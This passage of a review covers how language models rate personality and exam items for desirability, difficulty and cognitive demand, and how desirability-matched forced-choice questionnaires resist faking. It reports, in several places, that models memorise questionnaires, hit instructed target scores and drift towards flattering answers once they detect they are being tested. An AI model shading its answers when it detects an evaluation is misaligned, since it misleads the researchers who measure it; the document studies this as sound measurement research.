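| Reproduce the item (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a generic definition of the trait |
| Fill in the keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.41 for low-scoring models, depending on the questionnaire |
| Name the trait (accuracy score from 0 to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| State the points for each option (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
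| Reach a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires show strong contamination, though for item recall this is much truer of some models than of others. On average, the models' attempts to reproduce an item were no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would have been. GPT-5 came much closer. On the Big Five Inventory, it reached a similarity of 0.67 and filled in 84 per cent of the keywords, which is hard to explain without some memory of the text.

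The high scores on the other tasks are weaker evidence of contamination. A psychology student who had never seen the Big Five Inventory could tell that an item about being talkative measures extraversion and that "strongly agree" should earn the most points. The prompts also named the trait and reminded the model to reverse the scoring where necessary. Han and colleagues could separate memory from understanding by giving the models new items written in the same style. If the models scored just as well on these, understanding would be enough to explain the results.

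The distinction matters less for somebody who uses a model as an examinee, because in either case the model can identify what a question measures and which answer leads to which score. When GPT-5 was instructed to reach target scores on the Big Five Inventory, it reached every one without error. This doesn't show how it answers without a target, but Salecha and colleagues' results suggest that models also adjust their answers without instruction once they can detect that they are taking a personality test.

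If the rater has read the norms, the check against human judgement overstates how accurate its ratings will be for new items. An examinee that has read the questionnaire may get a score that partly reflects what it has learned about the questionnaire rather than how it tends to behave. When the same model does both jobs, the two problems can occur together. This could have happened in Okada and colleagues' study, because their statements are public and GPT-5, which had the best recall of the 21 models, was both a rater and an examinee. However, Han and colleagues did not test that set of statements.

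Newly written items help with both the rater and the examinee, because no norms or scoring key exist for either model to have memorized. Either model may still work out what an item measures. Matching paired statements for desirability partly addresses this problem, but an examinee can still identify the extraverted statement in a pair and choose it to appear extraverted.

### Whose judgement is the standard

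The value of agreement with human ratings depends on who the raters were. Three quarters of the raters in Leistner and colleagues' study were women, 36 per cent had a university degree, and most had joined through Facebook advertisements. The researchers consider GPT-4o a viable substitute for human desirability ratings, but only within "WEIRD" samples (people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies). A test builder in Lagos or Seoul can't infer from a correlation of 0.95 with these raters how well the model would match local judges.

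Hommel is more optimistic and argues that a model trained on 2.5 terabytes of text in 100 languages may reflect the general population better than a small panel does. The evidence for this is slight so far. Hommel's model agreed about equally well with laypeople and psychology students, but it had been trained on ratings from both groups. A large body of text is also not a representative sample of people, because some write far more than others and many write nothing that ends up online.

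How much culture affects desirability ratings is not entirely clear. Ryan, Bradburn and colleagues (2021, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) collected ratings of personality statements from judges in 34 countries and found few links between a society's cultural practices and what its judges rated as desirable. But judges in Confucian Asian, South Asian and sub-Saharan African settings rated cooperativeness, sensitivity and assertiveness as more desirable than judges in Latin America and most of continental Europe did. With fewer than five judges per country on average, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. A test builder could probably use one set of ratings for many traits in several countries, but would need local ratings for these three.

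The human ratings Hommel used all came from settings where nothing was at stake, but people have the most reason to flatter themselves when they want a job. *Spotting the "ideal" personality response* found that the ideal answer also depends on the job, so a researcher might ask a model to rate statements for a nurse or a sales manager. To check the model's ratings, the researcher needs ratings from people who know what employers in those fields look for, rather than general norms.

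When the examinee is a language model, ratings for "an adult person" may not be the right standard. Developers train their models to be helpful and polite, and the answer that looks best for an assistant may differ from the one that looks best for a person. Ambition, for instance, may be attractive in a job applicant but worrying in an AI system. If a model answers as an assistant, it may tend to pick one of two statements that are equally desirable for people. People could rate the statements again for an AI system, and comparing the two sets of ratings would show how many pairs are affected.

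Averages also hide disagreement among judges. Suppose all judges give "Prefer tea to coffee" a 5 on a nine-point scale, while half give "Question authority" a 2 and the other half an 8. Both statements average 5, so they appear perfectly matched. Yet every judge rates them three points apart, and an examinee who shares either view of authority can tell immediately which answer looks better.

Pavlov, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Item desirability matching in forced-choice test construction*, criticise the usual method of matching items because it compares only their average ratings, which assumes that each item has one true desirability. They propose measures of how closely the ratings of two items agree, and show with real data that matching on averages alone can pair items whose ratings agree rather poorly.

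Model ratings make this harder to detect. A test builder with a human panel can look at the individual ratings, but repeated ratings from a model can't replace them. The reliability of GPT-4o's desirability ratings rounds to 1.00, so repeated ratings of the same word hardly varied, even for words that divide people. Hommel suggests training models to predict how much judges disagree as well as their average rating. Conde and colleagues consider it an open question whether models can reproduce individual differences at all. Until someone shows that they can, a test builder who suspects a statement is divisive needs to collect ratings from people.

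It is also becoming harder to be sure that human ratings come from humans. Participants in online studies can have a language model answer for them, and some apps fill in rating scales automatically. If enough participants do this, the "human" average moves towards the model's ratings, and the two correlate more strongly even though the model has not improved. Conde and colleagues advise checking whether any participant's ratings agree more closely with those of a popular chatbot than with those of the other participants. Norms from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 largely avoid this problem, but they are also the most likely to be in models' training data.

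## Rating difficulty, cognitive demand and relevance

Difficulty is harder for a model to rate than desirability, partly because it depends on who is answering. The question about the train's average speed is hard for most ten-year-olds and trivial for most engineers.

Testers often describe this with the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, which puts examinees and items on one scale:

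probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

An examinee whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73 per cent if ability is one unit higher and 27 per cent if it is one unit lower. Testers estimate ability and difficulty from a record of who answered which items correctly.

The Rasch model allows an item to be easy for one group and hard for another, but it assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for every group. If this held for language models, a very able model could still rank items correctly for schoolchildren, because its few mistakes would be on the items that children find hardest.

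### Models rate exam questions as too easy

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from four exams. Each model received each question with its answer options and correct answer. Students had already answered these questions, so the researchers could compare the ratings with measured difficulty. They used Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and ignore whether the ratings are too high or too low overall.

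| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o's average of 0.40 is far below its 0.95 for desirability, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5 solves more of these questions than GPT-4.1 but rated their difficulty less well on three of the four exams. The stronger models' ratings bunched at the easy end of the scale. The models also agreed more with one another than with the students' results, which may be a sign of shared error.

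Li and colleagues attribute much of this to a "curse of knowledge", meaning that someone who finds a task easy struggles to see why others find it hard. Of the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70 per cent could be solved by over 90 per cent of the models. For SAT mathematics, the figure was 32 per cent.

Li and colleagues then treated the 21 models as a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty from the models' right and wrong answers. These estimates correlated with difficulty for students at only 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics, so what models find hard is a poor guide to what students find hard. Over the four exams the correlation averaged 0.28, the same as for the average model's difficulty ratings. The researchers conclude that the models' mistakes are an even worse guide than their ratings, but this is true only in comparison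 with a good rater such as GPT-4.1.

The models' difficulty ratings only weakly reflect which questions they answer wrongly. Given one question that a model answered wrongly and one that it answered correctly, the chance that it had rated the first as harder averaged 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5 did best, at 67 per cent.

These results don't show that people would rate difficulty better than models do. Li and colleagues cite evidence that experts' ratings also agree only weakly with measured difficulty. They did not have teachers rate the same questions, so the study lacks the comparison that a test builder choosing between a model and a panel of teachers would most want.

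### Severity accounts for part of the failure

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tested newer models on 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. Several of the researchers also worked on the previous study, and both studies had 1,338 reading and writing questions left after removing those with figures. The question sets therefore probably overlap heavily, so the second study is better read as an extension of the first than as independent confirmation.

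Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises calling a hard question easy four times as much as calling it medium. They trained several small language models on 1,010 labelled questions, then tested both these and the large prompted models on 217 others.

ConvBERT, a small model trained on the labelled questions, scored highest at 0.625. GPT-4.1 scored 0.578 without any examples, and a conventional statistical program that used only counts and readability measures of the text scored 0.549. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison, scored 0.197.

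With 217 questions, the gap between ConvBERT and GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. Both figures may also be somewhat too high, because each is the best of many configurations tried on those questions. GPT-4.1, for example, reached 0.578 at a temperature of zero but 0.447 at the default setting. The gap between either model and GPT-5.4 is much too large to be explained by chance or this selection.

GPT-5.4 rated 92 per cent of the medium questions and 57 per cent of the hard ones as easy. It rated fewer than 5 per cent of the hard questions as hard. GPT-5 rated no questions as hard. More reasoning before answering mostly made its ratings worse, and kappa fell from 0.410 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.198 at the default.

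Some of this is the same problem as severity in essay grading. A rater that calls nearly everything easy gets a poor kappa even if it puts the questions in a sensible order. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.457 with the true labels at the default setting, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.503 at its default temperature. A test builder who needs only an ordering, or who can rescale the ratings using some questions of known difficulty, loses less by using GPT-5 than its kappa suggests. But rescaling can't separate medium from hard questions given the same label.

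Assigning a model a role can also change its ratings. In a separate analysis of the 1,338 questions without figures, Wang and colleagues told the models to rate as a weak, average or good student. The weak-student prompt raised GPT-5's kappa from 0.136 to 0.433. For most other models the effect was small or inconsistent, and no role worked best for all models.

Li and colleagues tried similar roles and found that they helped mainly in combination. Averaging the ratings from all the prompts raised GPT-5's mean correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and that of the 21 models from 0.28 to 0.35. The researchers attributed the gain to noise cancelling out, because the models barely changed their behaviour when answering questions in these roles. Playing a weak student, GPT-5 still got 91.4 per cent of the SAT mathematics questions right, compared with 92.4 per cent with no role.

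### Simulating the examinees

In direct rating, the model reads an item and states how hard it is. A test builder can also estimate difficulty by simulated answering, where the model plays many different examinees who each answer the item and a program counts how many get it right. This second method requires the model to get some answers wrong, because the estimate is based on its mistakes.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. This US government survey tests a nationally representative sample of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12, and publishes the share who answered each question correctly.

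For each question, the researchers had a model play a class of 300 pupils: 75 below the basic skill level, 105 at the basic level, 75 proficient and 45 advanced. The prompt described what pupils at the given level can do and told the model to "completely forget that you are an AI model". The researchers used the share of simulated pupils who chose the right answer as the prediction. Each model gave 189,300 answers across the 631 questions.

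When ten open models directly estimated the percentage of pupils who would answer each question correctly, their estimates barely correlated with the real percentages (−0.14 to 0.14). GPT-4o's correlations were similarly weak, at 0.01 to 0.15.

With simulated answering, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and grade. Averaging the three best models, all from Google's Gemma family, raised the correlations to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. These figures are probably slightly too high, because Acquaye and colleagues chose the three models for their performance on the same questions. Averaging all ten models, which required no selection, still gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74.

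Simulation's advantage over direct rating may be smaller than it looks. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's direct ratings of SAT mathematics questions correlated at 0.55 with difficulty for students. Their prompt included the correct answer and asked for a step-by-step analysis, whereas Acquaye and colleagues asked for a percentage. The questions and the difficulty measures also differed, so nobody can tell from these two studies how much of the gap is due to the prompt. A fair comparison would test the best direct prompt and the best simulation on the same questions.

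Acquaye and colleagues report that models with weaker mathematics simulated pupils better. Gemma 2 9B answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, and its simulated class's results correlated with the national results at 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74 in the three grades. Qwen2.5 32B answered 93 per cent correctly, and its correlations were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.51. This makes sense, because a model that gets nearly everything right simulates a class of 300 excellent pupils, whose answers give little information about which questions are hard.

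But the pattern could also reflect the model family. Llama 3 8B was weaker at mathematics than Qwen3 4B (81 against 93 per cent), yet it made a much worse class, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.44 against 0.58 to 0.62. Within the Gemma family, the stronger Gemma 3 27B did better in grade 8 than the weaker Gemma 2 9B. To separate the effect of skill from that of family, researchers would need to compare many models of different strength from each developer.

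Adding first names typical of different genders and ethnic groups to the prompt also raised the correlations for a class of 50 by 0.07 to 0.10, enough to match or beat a class of 300 without names. Acquaye and colleagues can't say why. The names may have made the answers more varied, or the model may have reproduced stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, which would be a poor basis for a school test even if they improved the averages.

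Simulated pupils often make different mistakes from real ones. The most popular wrong answer was the same in both groups for only about 31 to 47 per cent of the questions. Acquaye and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25 per cent for questions with four options, but the chance level should be a third, because only three of the options are wrong. The simulation therefore gives some indication of how many pupils will fail a question, but very little of the misunderstanding behind it.

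The results also carried over poorly to other questions. On 150 mathematics questions from British middle schools, a class simulated by Gemma 2 9B reached a correlation of only 0.31. A model trained on real pupils' results reached 0.28, so those questions may be harder to predict by any method. The American questions are public, so contamination could have helped there. Acquaye and colleagues reply that a model that had memorised the national percentages should have done well at direct rating, and none did. That is a good argument that the models had not memorised the percentages, but they may still have memorised the questions and answers, which would affect how their simulated pupils respond.

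For now, simulation looks useful for sorting new mathematics questions before a trial with pupils, but too unreliable to replace the trial. It takes little computing, as Gemma 2 9B produced all 189,300 answers in under five hours on one graphics processor. The method needs a model that makes mistakes, and such models should remain available because anyone can keep a copy of an open model after its developer has moved on to stronger ones.

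### Rating demands for tests that models take

When the examinees are language models, difficulty for students is the wrong thing to rate. Researchers can measure difficulty for models directly by running them on the items, but it changes with every new release. Next year's models may all pass an item that half of this year's models fail.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what an item requires instead of how many examinees fail it. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 (demand at level 5 or higher). Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. They separately rate how hard the answer is to guess,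 which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

Each scale has a rubric that describes each level and gives three examples of it. In a classic test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, another girl moves it while Sally is away, and the examinee has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this item might score 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.

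These ratings can be used to define a model's ability in a way that doesn't depend on which other models took the test. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it passes half the items, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3. Adding hundreds of very hard science questions to the benchmark would lower the model's average mark, but its ability should stay at about 4.3. In the Rasch model, by contrast, estimates come from a whole group of examinees, so adding new language models to the group can change the estimates.

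To check the ratings, five people applied the rubrics to a sample of items. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index that compares the spread of their ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. They then settled their differences through the Delphi method, a structured procedure for reaching consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 across the scales. Zhou and colleagues call this figure a rank correlation in one place and the agreement index in another, but only the agreement index would be lower if GPT-4o rated every item too high.

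The stronger evidence comes from predicting whether a model would pass an item. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to make this prediction from the ratings. They compared it with a fine-tuned Llama model and a program that used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. Both worked from the item's text.

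The table shows how often each program predicted a higher chance of success on an item the model passed than on one it failed. Guessing would give 0.50, and the averages weight more accurate models more heavily.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
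| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted no better than the fine-tuned model, but training took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours of computing for the fine-tuned model. The ratings' predictive advantage grew as the items became less familiar. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate, so that close to 70 per cent of the items given a 70 per cent chance of success were successes. Prediction on new benchmarks was weakest for models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, at 0.71.

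GPT-4o's demand ratings were useful even though its difficulty ratings for pupils were poor, probably in part because the rubrics specify what each level means. The random forest also had a large advantage, because it learned from thousands of passes and failures by the same model whose results it then predicted. It could learn, for example, that a rating of 3 for logical reasoning is a serious obstacle for one model and none for another. The direct difficulty ratings for students had no such adjustment. ADeLe can therefore predict a model's results on new items without testing it on them, but only after that model has answered a large set of rated items.

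GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 examinees. Five other examinees also came from OpenAI: Babbage-002, Davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1-mini and o1. If GPT-4o's ratings partly reflected which items GPT-4o tends to get wrong, they should predict its own results unusually well. GPT-4o was the most predictable model on familiar tasks, at 0.88, but it was also the most predictable for the two programs that did not use its ratings. On new benchmarks, the ratings beat the fine-tuned program by 0.09 for GPT-4o and by 0.11 for Llama 3.1 405B, which comes from a different developer. These results show no sign that GPT-4o's ratings predicted its own results especially well, although this comparison can't detect errors that GPT-4o shares with all the other models.

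Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predict almost as well as all 19, which suggests that the scales overlap considerably. The battery has few items at level 5, and o1 already passed 84 per cent of the whole set. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second rubric, from 5 to 10, for the hardest items, so that old and new ratings stay on one scale.

They also designed the method so that others could add scales for propensities, meaning how a system tends to behave rather than what it can do, and researchers extended it to propensities in 2026. Propensities need a different kind of prediction because a model can have too much or too little of one for a given task. The same model can be too cautious for one task and not cautious enough for another, whereas knowing more chemistry doesn't make it worse at answering a chemistry question.

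### Whether an item fits its construct

An item can have a suitable difficulty and still measure the wrong thing. An item's relevance is how much it draws on the construct, the trait or ability the test is meant to measure. Test builders usually ask subject experts to judge relevance before trying the items on anyone.

Demand ratings can serve as relevance ratings for benchmarks. A good test of logical reasoning should contain items at many levels of logical demand and require little else. By GPT-4o's ratings, many benchmarks fall short. Items from a Chinese civil service exam, which is supposed to test logical reasoning, also make considerable demands on most other scales, so a model could fail them because it lacks knowledge. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of demand that they can't distinguish moderate ability from high ability.

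The ratings also show when difficulty comes from an irrelevant source. If an item consists of ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right, many examinees will fail it, but it requires no more mathematical skill than a single addition. A rating of overall difficulty would not distinguish this item from one that requires more skill, but separate ratings for quantitative reasoning and length can.

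For personality questionnaires, the corresponding task is to judge which trait a statement reflects and how much it also reflects other traits. Han and colleagues found that models can identify the trait well in familiar material such as published questionnaires. But those items had already passed expert review, and most of them clearly belong to one trait. A newly written statement such as "Avoid parties because people might judge me" is harder to place because it could indicate low extraversion, high neuroticism or both.

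A check on a model's relevance ratings should therefore include statements that experts rejected as well as those they kept. It should also test whether the ratings are confounded with desirability, as happened with GPT-4o's ratings of how common a trait is. A model that rates flattering statements as more relevant to conscientiousness than unflattering ones would fill the item pool with the statements that are hardest to match.

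## Building a questionnaire from items matched on desirability

"Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both averaged 8.07 in the desirability ratings that Okada and colleagues collected. An examinee who rates them separately on a Likert scale can give both the top answer, which raises the scores for conscientiousness and extraversion together. When the statements are presented as a matched pair, the examinee has to choose between the two traits, and if neither statement looks better, the choice should depend on the examinee's actual tendencies.

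Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) had already tried forced choice on language models in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. They gave six models both formats and report that forced choice showed differences between the models more clearly and depended less on temperature. Okada and colleagues added explicit desirability matching and a statistical model for scoring the answers.

### From choices to trait scores

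The simplest way to score 30 pairs is to give a point to the trait of each chosen statement. Every examinee then gets 30 points in total, so a high score on one trait forces lower scores on others. Somebody who is kind, organised, sociable, calm and curious has the same total as somebody who is none of these things. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They can show which traits are strongest within one examinee, but not how examinees compare with each other. They also distort the correlations between traits. Fully ipsative scoring of five traits biases these correlations by −0.25, according to the formula in *A Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Forced-Choice Questionnaire Assembly* (Escudero, Sorrel and colleagues, 2026).

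The fault lies in the scoring and not in the format itself, as Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, point out. A better method starts from a model of how traits produce choices and works backwards to the traits. The usual one is the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each statement has a utility for the examinee, meaning how well it seems to fit, and that the examinee tends to prefer the statement with the higher utility. In its simplest form, for a choice between two statements,

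probability of choosing statement 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ − a₂θ₂ + c))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the examinee's scores on the two traits, and the loadings a₁ and a₂ are how strongly each statement reflects its trait. The constant c is the advantage statement 1 has with every examinee, for instance because it looks more desirable. The curve has the same shape as in the Rasch model, but it compares two traits instead of ability and difficulty.

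A statement is positively keyed, with a positive loading, if it fits people who are high on the trait, and negatively keyed, with a negative loading, if it fits people who are low on it. Suppose that both loadings are 1 and c is 0. An examinee who scores 1 on both traits chooses the first statement half the time, and so does an examinee who scores −1 on both. The pair shows which trait is stronger but not whether the examinee is high or low on both. If the second statement instead has a loading of −1, the examinee who scores 1 on both traits chooses the first statement 88 per cent of the time, and the one who scores −1 chooses it 12 per cent of the time. Mixed-keyed pairs therefore provide information about level. Equally keyed pairs can provide some of this information, but only if their loadings differ.

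Okada and colleagues used a version for graded answers, in which the examinee indicates on a scale from 1 to 7 how much better one statement fits than the other. Six thresholds replace the constant c. The researchers fitted one model to all the forced-choice answers and a related one, the graded response model, to all the Likert answers, so that all examinees were on the same scale within each format.

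A model of this kind isn't always essential. In Bäckström and Björklund's (2023) simulations in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, simple sums recovered trait scores about as well as a Thurstonian model when the comparisons included both positively and negatively keyed statements. With only positively keyed statements, the sums produced the spurious negative correlations just described.

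### Choosing 30 pairs from 98 statements

With 98 statements on five traits, there are roughly 3,800 ways to pair two statements from different traits. Okada and colleagues had to choose 30 of these pairs without using any statement twice. They treated this as an optimisation problem and solved it in two stages:

1. Find the set of 30 pairs whose largest desirability gap is as small as possible.
2. Among all sets that achieve this, find the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps.

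The first stage prevents a good average from hiding a badly matched pair, which an examinee trying to look good could exploit. The second stage matches the remaining pairs more closely.

Without further conditions, the program might have chosen mostly statements about two or three traits. Okada and colleagues therefore required each trait to appear 12 times and each of the ten combinations of traits to appear three times. They also required 40 to 60 per cent of the pairs to be mixed-keyed, and at least 30 per cent of each trait's statements to be positively keyed and at least 30 per cent negatively keyed.

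The largest desirability gap within a matched pair in the finished questionnaire is 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 9, between "Believe that others have good intentions" (7.43) and "Can say things beautifully" (7.62). The average gap is 0.03 points. Escudero and colleagues give half a point on a five-point scale as a common limit for equally keyed pairs, equivalent to one point on a nine-point scale.

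The condition on keying helps less than it appears to. Only 12 of the 30 pairs are mixed-keyed, the minimum allowed, and all 12 involve neuroticism, the one undesirable trait. For example, "Respect others" is positively keyed for agreeableness, and its partner "Remain calm under pressure" is negatively keyed for neuroticism. If we rename neuroticism "emotional stability" and reverse its keys, all 30 pairs become equally keyed. Renaming a trait can't change how informative the answers are, so the pairs provide little information about whether an examinee is high or low on all five desirable traits at once.

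Matching ordinary personality statements on desirability tends to pair statements keyed in the same direction, because a statement that shows a desirable trait usually looks good and one that shows its absence usually looks bad. Mixed-keyed pairs, which combine one statement of each kind, are therefore hard to match. Escudero and colleagues score every trait in its desirable direction before counting these pairs, so that a pair doesn't count as mixed-keyed just because one trait is named for its undesirable end. In their simulations of 40-pair questionnaires matched for desirability, the best assembly method reached a reliability of 0.80 when a quarter of the pairs were mixed-keyed and 0.76 when none were. They allowed larger desirability gaps in the mixed-keyed pairs because close matches are rare among them.

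### Asking models to fake

Okada and colleagues gave the same 60 statements to nine models, including the two raters, once as Likert items and once as 30 pairs. Each model answered as 50 personas, imaginary people whose Big Five scores the researchers had drawn at random, with correlations between traits like those found in real people. The prompt described each trait in one sentence of adjectives, with words such as "very" or "a bit" to indicate its strength.

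Every persona answered both formats twice, once when asked to be honest and once when asked to "present yourself in the best possible light", for a total of 1,800 completed questionnaires. The second instruction deliberately asks for faking, so the experiment doesn't show how far matching reduces the drift towards flattering answers that Salecha and colleagues observed without any such request.

To measure faking, the researchers subtracted each persona's honest score on a trait from its score under the faking instruction. The effect size is

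d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a shift in the desirable direction. If conscientiousness rises by 0.8 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.4, d is 2.

Nine models and five traits give 45 effects per format. All 45 were positive and statistically significant in the Likert format, but only four were significant in the forced-choice format, where the average shift was also much smaller for every model.

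A questionnaire that measured nothing could also show small shifts in scores, so Okada and colleagues checked how well the scores recovered the personas' intended profiles. Under honest instructions, the Likert format often recovered the profiles better. In forced choice, most models' average correlations between intended and estimated scores still exceeded 0.50. They recommend Likert items when the test setting doesn't encourage flattering answers, and matched pairs when it does.

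### Other reasons for a smaller shift

The count of four out of 45 may understate the remaining shifts. With 50 personas and a correction for so many tests, an effect has to reach about 0.5 to be significant. But Okada and colleagues treat any effect above 0.2 as a reason for caution, and acknowledge that some models kept a noticeable shift.

The effect size also depends on how precisely each format measures. The Likert version collected 60 answers per persona and the forced-choice version 30. Fewer answers usually mean noisier scores, and noise makes the changes vary more from persona to persona, which increases the denominator of d. If the average change is 0.8, raising the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers d from 2 to 1, although the examinees faked just as much. Noise can't fully explain the difference between formats, because the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,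 which don't involve this denominator, also moved much less in forced choice.

Kreitchmann and colleagues had found the same loss of precision in people. They gave psychology students 60 statements both as Likert items and as 30 forced-choice pairs, and the scores from the pairs were considerably less reliable. As Okada and colleagues note, some of the loss in recovering personas is therefore probably due to pairs producing fewer answers.

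A more serious possibility is that the questionnaire resists faking only because its keying leaves it unable to measure overall level. When a model fakes in the Likert format, it moves towards the desirable end of all five traits. If it does the same in forced choice, and two paired statements have equal loadings, both utilities rise or fall by the same amount. The difference between them stays the same, and so does the answer. The scores would then hardly move even though the examinee was claiming to be better on every trait, and it would not matter whether GPT-5 could tell a rating of 8.1 from one of 8.6.

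The recovery check doesn't rule out the possibility that the questionnaire measures a persona's relative strengths but misses its overall level. In the correlations Okada and colleagues used to generate the personas, the five traits correlate at 0.31 on average once neuroticism is reversed. With traits this correlated, a questionnaire that measured relative strengths perfectly and overall level not at all would still correlate at about 0.74 with the intended trait scores, above the 0.70 that the researchers count as strong recovery. They could settle the question with their existing data by testing whether the forced-choice scores separate personas that are high on all five desirable traits from personas that are low on all five.

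An examinee could also respond to the faking instruction by answering "about the same" to every pair, which the graded format allows. All personas would then get nearly the same profile. Because the personas' intended scores average about zero, the average change would also be close to zero, and so would d, as if no faking had occurred. Comparing recovery under the two instructions would reveal this, but the researchers compared the formats using only recovery under honest instructions.

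Finally, the experiment did not include a forced-choice version with unmatched pairs or one with pairs matched on human ratings. The smaller shifts could therefore come from the forced-choice format itself, from roughly matching statements as desirable or undesirable, or from the finer matching that the models' ratings made possible. The experiment shows that the forced-choice questionnaire resists instructed faking better than Likert items do, but not how much of the improvement is due to the models' ratings.

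### How precise the matching is

A gap of 0.03 points is the difference between two model ratings. The gap between human ratings of the same items is likely to be much larger, and that gap matters for an examinee that has learned human preferences.

The correlation of 0.95 with the adjective ratings of Britz and colleagues implies a typical error of about 0.9 points for one statement, which is √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31, standard deviations. If the errors for the two statements in a pair are independent, the typical error in the difference between their ratings is 0.31 × √2, or 0.44, standard deviations.

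This is about 1.3 points on the nine-point scale if human ratings are spread about as widely as the models'. If the errors are normally distributed, about 13 of the 30 pairs would differ in human ratings by more than one point, the common limit for a good match.

This calculation treats the whole discrepancy as error in the models' ratings, although the human averages contain noise too. That noise is probably small, because 200 people rated each adjective. Even if one person's ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, the average of 200 would have a reliability of 0.995, and correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.950 to 0.952. The discrepancy also doesn't come from the models using the scale in a stretched or curved way, since the rank correlations, which ignore such differences, were no higher (0.943 and 0.947).

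The differences in wording and material may matter more. Some of the disagreement may not be error, because the human judges answered a slightly different question. But models may do worse on whole statements than on single adjectives. Errors may also be smaller near the ends of the scale, where ratings have less room to differ.

The rating errors of the two statements in a pair may also not be independent. If the models overrated every statement about agreeableness by half a point, the error would not cancel out, because the other statement in the pair always measures a different trait. The agreeableness statement would be the less attractive one in all 12 pairs that contain one.

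Under the same assumptions, two statements drawn at random from the 60 would typically differ by about 4.1 points in human desirability. Two drawn at random from the 32 that the models rated above 6 would differ by about 1.6 points, and two with identical model ratings by about 1.3. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from pairing good statements with other good ones, which a crude rater could do, and little comes from the fine matching. A forced-choice version that pairs these 32 statements at random would be a particularly informative comparison.

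Reducing the gaps to 0.03 also seems to restrict the optimiser's choice of pairs for little benefit. If the model ratings in a pair could differ by up to half a point, the typical gap in human ratings would rise only from about 1.28 to 1.31 points. The test builder could then choose more pairs whose loadings differ, which would give more information about overall level. Escudero and colleagues' best-performing program works this way, maximising reliability among all pairs within a fixed desirability limit. In most of their simulations, the limit lowered reliability by about 0.01 or less.

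### Evidence from people

*Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared four forced-choice questionnaires built from the same 60 statements about six traits. Each questionnaire had 20 groups of three statements, and in each group participants chose the statement that described them best and the one that described them least. The desirability ratings came from people, and a comparison of this kind is missing for language models.

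2,147 people gave usable honest answers to one of the four versions and to a Likert version. Three months later, 1,177 people answered again while imagining they were applying for their dream job. The table shows the average rise in scores, in standard deviations, and how closely the honest forced-choice scores agreed with the honest Likert scores. Both columns are corrected for unreliability.

| Version | Average largest gap in a group (five-point scale) | Mixed-keyed groups out of 20 | Rise when faking | Correlation with Likert scores |
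|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
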